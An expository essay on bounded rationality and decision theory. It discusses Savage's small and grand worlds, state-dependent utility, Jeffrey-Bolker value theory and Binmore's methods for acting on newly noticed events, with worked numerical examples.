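Approximating the ideal answer may be no easier than finding it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, use the example of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence. Suppose a doctor knows how illnesses and symptoms depend on one another, and wants to find the combination of illnesses that is most probable given a patient's symptoms. With 20 possible illnesses, each present or absent, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations to compare.

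In general this problem is NP-hard, and it remains so even if the doctor will settle for a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or merely above some fixed threshold, however low. Random sampling does not solve the general problem either. Kwisthout (2016) notes this for the related task of computing probabilities in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

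This is compatible with researchers' everyday experience that approximate methods often run quickly. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the methods do well on some kinds of problem and badly on others. If the web of dependencies is simple enough, for instance, even the exact answer is feasible to compute. The speed then comes from the simple structure rather than from accepting an approximate answer.

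"Approximate" can also mean several things. An explanation may be nearly as probable as the best one yet involve completely different illnesses, which matters a great deal to a doctor choosing a treatment. And a method that usually finds the best explanation may be wildly wrong when it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues ask anyone who claims that people approximate a rational model to say in which sense, and to show that approximation in that sense is feasible. This seems a fair demand, and the backpack problem shows that it is sometimes easy to meet. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?*, goes further and argues that the mind does not approximate Bayesian rationality on any reasonable understanding of approximation.

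### Whether less incoherence is better

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have made the approximation defence more precise. They show that an agent whose degrees of belief, or *credences*, break the rules of probability can, on suitable measures, reduce its incoherence in ways that bring benefits long before it becomes fully coherent.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't, though the two should add up to 1. If she is willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and the same for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, buying both loses her 20 cents whatever happens. One can also measure how inaccurate her credences are by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares.

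| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving both credences from 0.6 to 0.55 halves her sure loss and makes her more accurate whatever the weather. The two credences can be plotted as a point in a square. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal joining the two corners where one credence is 1 and the other is 0, and those corners represent the two possible truths. Moving any point off the diagonal straight toward it brings that point closer to both corners.

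The last row shows why the direction matters. Someone who moves from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 also becomes perfectly coherent, but if it stays dry, she is about three times as inaccurate as before. So the result shows that a beneficial route to coherence exists, not that every step helps. That route is obvious with two credences but may be very hard to find with hundreds of logically connected claims, because even telling whether so many credences are coherent is a hard problem.

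This answers the objection from the second best for one important kind of fault, but not for the builder's. She has left something out, and her credences may still be perfectly coherent.

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2021) raises a different doubt about ranking people by their distance from the ideal. Carr discusses an imaginary reasoner who jumps from the basic axioms of arithmetic straight to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The axioms do imply the theorem, so the jump brings him closer to logical omniscience. Yet most people would call it a lucky guess and would not think the belief rational. Carr's explanation is that people need a small set of shared rules to judge whose word to trust, and that this jump does not follow any of them. The example shows that ordinary judgements of rationality do not track distance from the ideal, but not that the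 jump leaves the reasoner any worse off.

### An ideal that gives no instructions

Carr nevertheless defends the study of ideal rationality. *Epistemology Idealized* (2013) observes that philosophers working in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, have over the centuries mostly begun with the best that human beings might hope to achieve and then charted how they fall short. Modern ideal epistemology often starts further from real people, with agents who are logically omniscient and have infinitely precise credences.

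One common defence compares these agents to the frictionless planes of physics, which help physicists isolate one force before adding the others. The comparison is not very close, because physicists later add friction and regard the result as a better model, while many philosophers regard the ideal as the final standard. Carr accepts this difference and holds that the ideal norms are genuine norms for human beings, who simply fail to satisfy them.

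That seems to break the rule that nobody ought to do what they can't. Carr answers that what someone ought to do is the best thing possible *given certain circumstances*, and that speakers vary which circumstances they treat as fixed. If Kerry's library books are due at six, she ought to return them by six. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both rest on the same library rules. Similarly, a person ought never to forget any evidence, but given that she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. Ideal epistemology treats no human limitations as fixed, while non-ideal epistemology treats some as fixed.

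The economist Amartya Sen's objection to ideal theories of justice also applies here. A hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world, and someone choosing between two imperfect options may likewise not need to know what a perfect one would be. Carr replies that only the ideal is free of arbitrary choices. We excuse people for having limited memories and calculating slowly, but not for overrating their own driving or seeing causes in coincidences. Carr finds no principled line between these limitations, since both kinds are widespread and practice can reduce both. Non-ideal standards therefore depend partly on convention or context, and anyone who wants to know what rationality fundamentally is has to study the ideal.

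This defence is stronger for belief than for choice. Carr accepts that what people ought to *do* depends on their individual abilities. For example, Jeff Bezos may have a duty to donate $123 billion, while most people have no such duty because they can't. Carr also notes that "can" has more than one sense, since someone may be unable to grasp her ankles from a backbend today but able to do it after a few years of stretching. In a practical decision, though, the deadline usually settles which sense is relevant, without any need for a convention. A participant with five minutes to fill a backpack cannot use the mathematics she might learn next year.

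### Starting from bounded agents

Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* for the opposite approach. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he described the task as finding a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities that organisms actually have. Many philosophers now work this way. Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, notes that ideal and non-ideal theories often have different targets and need not conflict, but also sketches how non-ideal theorists could be more hostile to ideal theory.

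David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) is one of the most developed attempts to start from bounded agents. Thorstad treats inquiry as an activity with benefits and drawbacks like any other, and asks which available method of inquiry does the most good. On this view, a person may be right to use a quick method even if it leaves her with some beliefs that an ideal reasoner would reject. Carr could agree with much of this, because the ideal can still serve as a standard for beliefs while Thorstad's theory guides inquiry.

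Millgram (2019) is less conciliatory. He argues in *Bounded Agency* that the decision theorist's ideal is often "not merely infeasible but moot". If someone's preferences are too disorderly to yield a utility function, she has no expected utility to maximise, so a rule of thumb can't be a simpler substitute for maximising it.

Millgram extends the argument to the ability to stay on course despite distractions, which he takes to be central to agency. A person who makes firm plans does well in a stable society and badly in a failed state. Someone who does more of whatever feels good can drop a goal that no longer matters, but is also prone to addiction. An agent who stayed on course in every environment would have to keep changing what motivated it. Millgram thinks nobody understands what it would mean for such an agent to keep the same mission, because its reasons for caring about the mission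 would change too. This is an interesting problem for theories of agency, but it threatens Savage's theory less than the point about utility functions does, because the theory ranks acts and doesn't require perseverance.

Savage's answer to inconsistent preferences was to reflect on them until they became consistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and reflection does not weaken any of the three preferences. She can restore consistency by reversing any one of them. Reversing the first makes B her best option, reversing the second makes it C, and reversing the third makes it A. Each solution changes exactly one preference, so the advice to come as close as possible to the ideal gives her no reason to choose one option over the others.

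## Savage's small worlds and the grand world

Reflection may not tell people how to repair inconsistent preferences. A more basic objection is that nobody has a complete set of preferences. Savage's answer was that people should apply his theory to small, artificially simplified problems. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he tried to work out when this is safe, and found that a person's choices in a simplified problem can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities.

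### Two proverbs

Savage contrasted "Look before you leap", which stands for choosing a complete policy in advance, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which stands for leaving later decisions until they arise. He saw some truth in both. He thought people should look ahead when it takes little enough effort, but that innumerable decisions would take too much effort to consider unless they arise.

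Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life in advance because nobody could carry out the task, not because the person might regret the plan if things turned out unexpectedly.

Savage made "Look before you leap" his subject anyway, because he thought that someone who crosses bridges one at a time still has to compare his options before acting. Such a person ignores most of the rest of his life while comparing them. A man choosing a restaurant for tonight, for example, looks ahead only as far as the end of the meal. So for Savage, crossing a bridge when one comes to it means confining attention to a world small enough that one can look before leaping there. The bridge proverb is therefore about how large a problem to take on, which one then solves by looking before leaping.

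### Whether Savage banned his theory from large worlds

Binmore reads the passage as a ban on applying Savage's theory to large worlds. On his account, Savage asserted "very firmly" that the theory is genuinely valid only in a small world, so we need a different theory for large ones. If he is right, economists who apply the theory to every kind of decision are using it in a way Savage rejected.

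Savage's text supports about half of this. He thought that nobody could carry out the theory's instructions except in artificially small problems, and he wrote that his book could claim to be realistic only if some of the separate decisions people face work like one grand decision in miniature. But he did not say that the postulates stop being correct when a problem gets too big. He wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and he was even tempted to use the entire past, present and future history of the universe as the single world for every problem. He decided against this mainly because that description is vague, perhaps incurably, and he added that modest worlds are often simpler to work with.

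Later in the book, Savage described the extreme idealisation that had guided his whole argument, in which a person has only one decision to make, how to live. He added in a footnote that this does not mean newborn babies choose a policy for life. The theory therefore applies first to this largest problem, and a small world is satisfactory only if it agrees with that problem. Binmore, by contrast, holds that the theory is valid only in small worlds. In practice the two may not disagree much, since neither thinks a real investor can plan for every possible future.

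*How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) offers another reading, in which Savage called it "preposterous" to assume a complete list of possible events. Savage used the word for carrying the principle of looking before leaping to extremes. The way he constructed small worlds required a complete list even for the smallest of them.

### Merging states instead of leaving them out

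Suppose someone cares only about the one brown egg in a box of a dozen. She can use a small world with two states, in which the brown egg is either rotten or good. The world of the whole dozen has 4,096 states, and the brown egg is rotten in 2,048 of them. The small world merges those 2,048 states into one, since they differ only in the condition of the other eleven eggs. Savage stressed that a smaller world comes from neglecting distinctions between states, not from ignoring some of the states. He allowed people to drop states they regard as virtually impossible, but treated this as a separate operation.

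If a cook divides the possibilities into "rotten" and "not rotten", a hard-boiled egg counts as "not rotten", so her list is complete. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet in most of the states grouped under "not rotten" and something worse in a few, so she should set its utility there slightly below 100. But if she hasn't thought of hard-boiled eggs, she will write down 100, and her table will be no better than one that leaves them out.

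A small world in Savage's sense presupposes a *grand world*, his term for an imaginary, complete decision problem in which every relevant distinction has already been drawn. Savage said that he talked about the grand world with "tongue in cheek", for want of a better method. Binmore's large world is different because it is a real situation that an agent cannot think through in advance.

### Jones and the cars

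In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats this as a choice between three sure enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile, and its advantages outweigh this only if Jones manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm. He would want neither car if he expected large bills from an illness in the family, and would be glad of either if he feared high inflation. The convertible, which the simplest analysis treats as a consequence, is therefore a gamble on the holiday, the family's health and inflation.

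To turn the grand world into a small one, Savage simplified both the states and the consequences. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, as with the eggs. Each small-world consequence is a grand-world *act*. Owning the convertible, for instance, leads to a particular consequence in each grand-world state. A small-world act assigns one small-world consequence to each small-world state, much as a lottery ticket assigns prizes. Savage imagined tickets that could win Jones the sedan, the convertible, $1,000 or nothing. Even "nothing" is not a sure consequence, because life without a car is also uncertain.

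A cash prize doesn't fit this scheme perfectly, because Savage thought it was more accurately described as an opportunity to choose among many purchases later. For simplicity, he treated it as equivalent to the best use the person could make of it.

Savage gave another example to explain what a true consequence would be. Before a picnic, someone can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. The buyer prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic was not going to be near water. Savage answered that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. If one keeps adding detail like this, each consequence eventually has the same value in every state. But Savage admitted that a consequence in this sense is "an idealization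 that can perhaps never be well approximated".

### When a small world yields the wrong probabilities

Savage stipulated that Jones prefers one small-world act to another if and only if he prefers the corresponding grand-world act, so Jones's small-world choices are right by definition. This does not settle whether someone who applied Savage's theorem to these choices alone would recover Jones's real probabilities and utilities.

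A small world that satisfies the seven postulates is a *pseudo-microcosm*. If its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world, it is a *microcosm*. (Drechsler uses "pseudo microcosm" more narrowly, for small worlds that represent the grand world badly.)

Suppose that next year will be either dry or wet, and that Jones thinks these equally likely. To him a convertible is worth 10 in a dry year and 2 in a wet one, and having no car is worth 0 in either. Leaving the sedan aside for now, there are four tickets he might hold:

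| Ticket | Value if dry | Value if wet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible in any case | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Convertible only if dry | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Convertible only if wet | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No car in any case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sixth postulate requires events as improbable as one likes, which two kinds of weather cannot provide. So the small world also includes an endless series of fair coin tosses, which are unrelated to the weather and to how much Jones would enjoy a car.

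The other postulates hold as well. Savage showed that the first, second and seventh hold automatically in any small world with finitely many prizes. The third holds because Jones prefers the convertible to no car in both kinds of year. The fourth requires that the choice of prize not affect which event he would rather bet on, and it holds automatically when there are only two prizes. The fifth requires only that he prefer one prize to the other.

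Savage measures how confident Jones is of a dry year by finding a coin-toss event on which Jones would just as soon bet. A ticket that wins the convertible only if the year is dry is worth 5 to him. A ticket that wins it on a coin-toss event with chance c is worth 6c, because the tosses tell him nothing about the weather. The two are equal when c = 5/6. (No finite number of tosses yields exactly this chance, but an endless series does.) This method would therefore imply that Jones is 5/6 sure of a dry year, although he is only 1/2 sure.

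The general formula works in the same way. Let h be the better prize and g the worse one, let P be the agent's real probability, and let E stand for expected utility in the grand world. Consider the act that gives h if an event B happens and g otherwise. The agent gets the value of g in any case, plus the advantage of h over g if B happens. So the act is worth

E(g) + P(B) × E(h − g | B),

where the last term is the average advantage of h over g given that B happens. In the small world, an agent with probability Q(B) would value the same act at

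E(g) + Q(B) × E(h − g).

These must be equal, because the choices are the same in both worlds. Therefore

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Q(B) is the share of the expected advantage of h over g that falls in B. In Jones's case, dry years contribute half of 10, or 5, and wet years contribute half of 2, or 1. The expected advantage is therefore 6, and Q(dry) = 5/6. The shares add up to 1, and the third postulate ensures that none is negative, so Q obeys the rules of probability and looks like an ordinary set of beliefs.

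The small world does give the convertible the correct utility, 6, which is its expected utility in the grand world. Savage proved that utilities match in this way in every pseudo-microcosm, and he found the result somewhat surprising.

### Betting money on the weather

Q causes no errors as long as Jones chooses only between tickets for a convertible. It gives the dry-year ticket a value of 5/6 × 6 = 5 and the wet-year ticket a value of 1/6 × 6 = 1, both of which are correct. Jones's real probability, combined with a utility of 6 for the convertible, would give both tickets a value of 3, so Jones would accept a tiny bribe to swap a ticket worth 5 for one worth 1.

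An adviser could easily make this mistake by taking the chance of a dry year from weather records, asking Jones separately how much he wants a convertible, and multiplying the two. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) makes the general point that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility when the model explicitly includes every uncertainty, but do not by themselves justify it in a small world.

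Q causes trouble when someone uses it outside the small world. Suppose a dollar is worth the same to Jones in dry and wet years, and a bookmaker charges $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the year is dry. Under Q the ticket is worth $83.33, a gain of $8.33. Under Jones's real beliefs it is worth $50, so he loses $25 on average by buying it. If he relied on Q, he would also turn down a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the year is wet, even though it is worth $50 to him.

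Jones may avoid these mistakes, because he can ask himself how likely a dry year is. But an economist who inferred Jones's beliefs from his bets on the convertible, as Savage's theory recommends, would get them wrong. Asking Jones directly does not fit the theory very well, since Savage thought it very important that preferences show in a person's decisions and not in answers to introspective questions.

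Watching more of the same decisions wouldn't help. Suppose Smith, unlike Jones, really is 5/6 sure of a dry year and would enjoy a convertible equally in any weather.

| | Real chance of a dry year | Convertible if dry | Convertible if wet | Dry-year ticket | Wet-year ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1/2 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smith | 5/6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Jones and Smith make the same choice between any two tickets for a convertible, even if the tickets also depend on coin tosses. So nobody can tell from these choices which of them expects a dry year and which merely likes convertibles better in the sun.

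Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. The economist Jacques Drèze set it out in full in 1961, and the game theorist Robert Aumann did so later in an exchange with Savage. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage remarked in that exchange that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the problem.

### Why lotteries are safe

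The gap between Q and P disappears if, for every event B in the small world and every pair of prizes,

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g).

The average advantage of one prize over another must be the same whatever happens in the small world. The two terms then cancel in the formula for Q(B), leaving P(B). The convertible fails this condition because its advantage over no car is 10 in a dry year, 2 in a wet year and 6 overall. A sedan worth 5 in any weather would meet it, and Jones's bets for a sedan would show that he gives a dry year a probability of 1/2.

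An ordinary lottery also meets the condition. If someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the number drawn normally has no effect on how much a person would enjoy a car. Savage mentioned an exception for cases where the person, or someone he has dealings with, holds other tickets. For instance, if Jones's brother will win a car when number 7 comes up, Jones may then have less use for a car of his own.

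Savage admitted, though, that outside lotteries the condition "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He looked for a way around this. In a pseudo-microcosm, Q equals P if even one pair of unequally good prizes meets the condition, so it would be enough to include two prizes that each have the same value in every state. But saying that a prize has the same value in every state already makes a claim about the whole grand world. Savage wrote that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced this point into his "reluctant mind". He still felt there was little risk of being misled by a small world, though he called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

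Savage was right that misleading small worlds can often be detected because they violate his postulates. Suppose we add the sedan, worth 5 in any weather, to Jones's small world. Jones prefers the convertible overall, by 6 to 5, but he would prefer the sedan if he knew that the year would be wet, which violates the third postulate. He would also rather bet on a dry year than on a coin-toss event with a 3/4 chance when the prize is a convertible (5 against 4.5), but not when it is a sedan (2.5 against 3.75), which violates the fourth. A small world that includes a variety of prizes can mislead without violating a postulate only if the advantage of every prize over every other is spread across the events in the same proportions, which is unlikely for prizes as different as cars, umbrellas and bathing suits.

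A small world with cash prizes can satisfy Savage's postulates and still misrepresent an agent's beliefs, and this needn't be a coincidence. Suppose a farmer thinks dry and wet years equally likely, but every sum of money matters twice as much to her in a wet year, because rain ruins her harvest. Her bets satisfy the postulates however many cash prizes the small world includes, but they suggest that she is 2/3 sure of a wet year. Savage's own mathematical example of a misleading small world has the same structure, since every prize in it is a multiple of a single payoff. Because real bets are so often for money, the risk seems less remote than he thought.

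### No rule for choosing a small world

Coarse consequences can distort a person's probabilities. One could try to close the gap by describing the prizes in more detail. If Jones replaces "convertible" with "convertible in the sun", worth 10, and "convertible in the rain", worth 2, each consequence has a fixed value. But Savage's acts are arbitrary functions from states to consequences, so Jones would have to rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him a year of driving in the sun if the year is wet.

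*A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* describes some later models that identify each consequence with a pair of an act and a state. A convertible in a dry year and a convertible in a wet year are then different consequences. This avoids the assumption that a prize has the same value in every state. But no consequence can then occur in two states, so one can no longer measure belief as Savage did, by moving the same prize from one event to another.

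Savage wrote that he was unable to formulate criteria for selecting small worlds, including how much detail they should contain. He suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience and does not follow any sharp general rules. He took some comfort in everyone having a lot of practice at this and in people largely agreeing in their choices, but people may also agree because they all overlook the same thing.

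*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects a more basic part of Savage's picture, the view that small-world preferences are by definition grand-world preferences. On that view, spelling out more considerations can never change which act is best, but in real deliberation it often does. Jones, for example, may prefer the convertible until he thinks about what it costs to repair a canvas roof. *Defeasible Decisions* proposes that people begin with a small world, treat its conclusion as provisional, and enlarge the world over time.

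An obvious objection is that people who change their minds like this may accept one bet, think further, and then favour a second bet that guarantees a loss when combined with the first (together, the bets form a *Dutch book*). *Defeasible Decisions* replies that nobody would take the second bet after committing to the first. This works for two simple bets, but it assumes that people notice when their commitments conflict, and someone with many commitments in a complicated world may not.

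### Expected utility as an argument by analogy

The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concluded that Savage's view of how people ought to choose needed revision. According to Drechsler, Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and pointed out that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with it. In Shafer's version of the omelet problem, a guest can taste whether an egg is less than 36 hours old, so the cook has to split "good" into "good and fresh" and "good and stale". The six-egg omelet then becomes a gamble between a superb omelet and an ordinary one. She could go on to split the states by the quality of the butter or the guest's mood, and it is hard to see what a final table would look like.

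Savage might have agreed, tongue in cheek, that the grand world is a fiction. Shafer's more important disagreement with him is about where preferences and probabilities come from. For Savage, a good small world reveals part of a complete set of preferences. Shafer emphasised that people construct their probabilities and preferences, along with the small worlds in which they make these judgements. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is merely an argument based on comparing a real decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better.

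Shafer's view fits Savage's mathematics fairly well. In a pure game of chance, the result of the draw does not affect what the prizes are worth, and this is the condition that makes a small world safe. A bet that wins a convertible in a dry year does not meet this condition, because the weather also affects what the convertible is worth. An adviser can therefore start testing the analogy by asking whether the event that decides who wins also changes the value of the prize. Jones can answer this without a complete theory of the world.

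The view also has a drawback. Suppose one analysis of Jones's problem favours the sedan and another the convertible, and their analogies seem equally good. Savage could at least say what it would mean for one of them to be right, even if nobody could find out which. If Jones has no preferences beyond those he constructs, there may be no fact about which analysis is right, and he can only compare the arguments.

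### Judgements that could fit into a grand world

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce keeps the grand world as a standard but demands less of the agent. He requires that the agent's small-world judgements fit into some coherent set of judgements about the grand world, but the agent does not have to work out what that larger set is.

This requirement can rule out some combinations of claims. Suppose Jones says that he is 5/6 sure of a dry year, that a convertible is worth five times as much to him in a dry year as in a wet one, and that, with a convertible as the prize, he is indifferent between betting on a dry year and betting on a coin-toss event with a 5/6 chance. No coherent grand world fits all three claims. If a convertible is worth 5 in a dry year and 1 in a wet one, dry years contribute 5/6 × 5 = 25/6 to its expected value, and wet years contribute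 1/6. The dry-year bet should therefore match a coin-toss event with a 25/26 chance. Jones has to give up at least one of his claims, and he can discover this without listing any further states.

However, the requirement is too easy to meet if someone knows only which tickets Jones prefers, because Jones's real beliefs and Smith's beliefs are both coherent extensions of the same choices. The requirement also doesn't help the cook who has never thought of a hard-boiled egg. She would be unprepared for the egg even if her judgements fit into a coherent grand world that includes one.

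According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also argued that the philosopher David Lewis's version of *causal decision theory* does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, not by what it would be evidence for. *Interventionist decision theory* tries to adapt Lewis's theory to small-world decisions with causal models, which represent how some factors in a situation influence others.

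### Values that do not depend on the partition

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does not separate states, acts and consequences. All of them are propositions, such as "the year is dry" or "Jones buys a convertible", and each proposition has a probability and a value. The value of a proposition A is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is given A:

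V(A) = P(X₁ | A) × V(A and X₁) + P(X₂ | A) × V(A and X₂) + ...

Here X₁, X₂ and so on can be any *partition*, meaning a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The result is the same for every partition. To see this, suppose that Jones is as likely as not to get his holiday, whatever the weather, and that buying the convertible has these values:

| | Holiday | No holiday |
|---|---|---|
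| Dry year | 14 | 6 |
| Wet year | 3 | 1 |

If Jones thinks only about the weather, the convertible is worth 10 in a dry year and 2 in a wet one, which averages 6. If he thinks only about the holiday, the convertible is worth 8.5 with a holiday and 3.5 without one, which also averages 6. Averaging all four combinations of weather and holiday gives 6 again.

The theory also handles Jones's tickets correctly. The ticket that wins a convertible only in a dry year is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5. This uses his real probability, because the value of winning is the value of a convertible *in a dry year*, which is 10. Savage's small world had only one value for the convertible, 6, and could get the right answer only by distorting the probability. Jones also doesn't have to rank a wet year of driving in the sun, since he can leave out any proposition he considers impossible.

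But the theory does not solve the problem of recovering beliefs from choices. Suppose Jones has already bought the convertible, so that his prospects as a whole are worth 6, and that nothing he can imagine is worth −6 or less. We can then multiply the probability of every proposition by (V + 6)/12, where V is its value, and replace its value with 12V/(V + 6). The probability of a dry year rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the values of dry and wet years change from 10 and 2 to 7.5 and 3. Jones's prospects as a whole are still worth 6. The new probabilities and values obey all the rules of the theory, and the propositions keep the same order of value. Jones's preferences are therefore the same, so we can't tell from them whether he is 1/2 or 2/3 sure of a dry year.

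Joyce's book offers a way to obtain unique probabilities and utilities from a person's judgements about which propositions are more probable, together with their preferences. This seems a sensible remedy, but it gives up Savage's aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone.

The theory also doesn't explain which distinctions a real person should think about. All partitions give the same answer to an agent whose values are already coherent, but most people have to work their values out. Jones might put the convertible at 8 when he first considers it, and at 6 once he thinks about rain. The theory implies that at least one of these figures is wrong, but not that he should have thought about rain. Bolker's mathematics also assumes that any proposition can be divided further, so there is no finest partition at which Jones could stop. A cook who has never thought of a hard-boiled egg has no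 proposition about one, so her average will leave it out however she divides the possibilities.

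## Acting on an incomplete list of possibilities

A cook assigns probabilities to an egg being good or rotten, then cracks it and finds it hard-boiled. She still has to make breakfast, but Savage's theory does not specify how she should revise her probabilities. Several theories are meant to guide an agent in this position without assuming a complete list of states, but each requires the agent to know something else instead.

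### Where a prior comes from

In the textbook account, an agent starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it holds before the evidence comes in, and revises it using Bayes' rule. Binmore thinks the agent instead starts with gut feelings and should work out its prior from them. Because gut feelings are more reliable the more evidence the agent has, it should imagine every course of events it might observe, ask what it would believe after each, and adjust the answers until they are consistent.

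Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice is thinking of investing in a restaurant, and her first guess is that it has a 50% chance of surviving the year. She thinks a newspaper critic is as likely to praise it as to pan it. After a good review she would put its chances at 90%, and after a bad one at 30%. These opinions are inconsistent, because the average of 90% and 30% is 60%. If Alice trusts her judgements about the reviews more than her first guess, she will raise the guess to 60%. Her opinions then look like this:

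| | Survives | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good review | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bad review | 0.15 | 0.35 |

If the review is good, Alice uses Bayes' rule to divide 0.45 by 0.50, which gives the 90% she had already decided on. Binmore therefore describes the rule as a "book-keeping tool" that saves her from remembering all her conclusions.

Now suppose the council closes the street for six months of roadworks, which Alice never imagined. The table has no row for this, and if she had thought of it earlier, she might have filled in the other rows differently. By using Bayes' rule, she can only recover the results of thinking she has already done, so she has no particular reason to rely on it here.

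Another Bayesian argument for the rule is that someone who plans to revise her beliefs differently can end up accepting a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. But this argument is about plans for foreseen events, and nobody can offer Alice a bet on roadworks without making her think of them.

The weak point in Binmore's account is how people adjust their guesses to make them consistent. He admits that nobody has a model of this. Alice could have kept her first guess of 50% and lowered the 90% to 70%, which would have been just as consistent but given her a different prior.

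### Numbers for newly noticed events

Binmore's own theory, in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), applies just after a surprise, when the agent can distinguish new events but has no probabilities for them. He imagines a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table. She hears people betting only on low numbers (1 to 18) and high numbers (19 to 36), and comes to give each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even. The anthropologist can now distinguish four events, such as "odd and low", but she still has probabilities only for low and high.

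The same thing happens with an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 others, each of which is black or white. The agent gives red a probability of 1/3 and "not red" a probability of 2/3. Binmore calls these *measured* events. White is not a measured event, but the measured ones set limits on it:

- The *inner measure* of white is the probability of the largest measured event that lies entirely inside it. Only the impossible event does, so the inner measure is 0.
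- The *outer measure* of white is the probability of the smallest measured event that contains it. This is "not red", so the outer measure is 2/3.

To compare bets, the agent needs a single number for each event E. One way to get it is the *Hurwicz criterion*, which takes a weighted average:

π(E) = (1 − α) × inner measure + α × outer measure.

A small α makes the agent pessimistic about bets with unknown odds. Another way to combine the inner and outer measures is to take their geometric mean, which with equal weights is the square root of their product.

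| Bet wins on | Inner to outer measure | Arithmetic mean (α = 1/2) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 to 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| White | 0 to 2/3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Red or white | 1/3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Black or white | 2/3 to 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean treats black and white as equally likely. Using the geometric mean instead makes an agent averse to unknown odds. The geometric mean also works well with Bayes' rule, because dividing one geometric mean by another gives the same result as dividing the inner and outer measures separately and then taking their geometric mean. Binmore has called it the more attractive option for these reasons.

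But the geometric mean makes a bet on white worthless, although as many as 20 of the 30 balls may be white. This is a serious problem for a theory of surprises, because a newly noticed event is often part of an old one, as "odd and low" is part of "low". Its inner measure is then zero, so the agent would treat it as impossible when betting on it.

Binmore's 2016 paper argues for the arithmetic mean with equal weights. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. If the ball is white, the agent wins if the first coin lands heads, and if the ball is not white, she wins if the second does. She has an even chance whichever ball comes out, so the bet should be worth 1/2. To find its inner and outer measures, consider the four ways the coins can land:

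- Both heads: she wins whatever the ball.
- Only the first heads: she needs white, which has a measure between 0 and 2/3.
- Only the second heads: she needs red or black, which has a measure between 1/3 and 1.
- Both tails: she loses.

Averaging the four gives an inner measure of 1/3 and an outer measure of 2/3. The arithmetic mean of these with equal weights is 1/2, which is correct, while the geometric mean is about 0.47. Binmore proves that only the arithmetic mean with equal weights gives the right answer for every bet of this kind.

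The argument depends on the agent using only inner and outer measures. If she considered each possible mixture of black and white, she would see that her chance of winning is 1/2 in all of them. She could then dislike unknown odds and still value this bet correctly.

Even with equal weights, the resulting numbers need not behave like probabilities. If the Martian learns that the wheel has 36 numbers, each one has an inner measure of 0 and an outer measure of 1/2, so each gets 1/4, and the 36 values add up to 9. She would pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given number comes up, but if she bought tickets for all 36 numbers at that price, she would spend $9 to win $1. Binmore avoids this by having her value a gamble as a whole instead of adding up its parts. He calls his rule *expectant utility*, to suggest that it is a stopgap until she has more information.

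Grant, Roorda and Yang (2024), in *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility*, apply a similar idea to acts. They describe an act as precisely as the measured events allow. A bet on white, for example, leads to "lose" if the ball is red and to "win or lose" if it is not. The agent then needs a utility for the set "win or lose" instead of a probability for white.

In both theories, the agent must already know which new distinctions to draw. Neither covers how the Martian should act before the new player arrives, or how to prepare for the next surprise.

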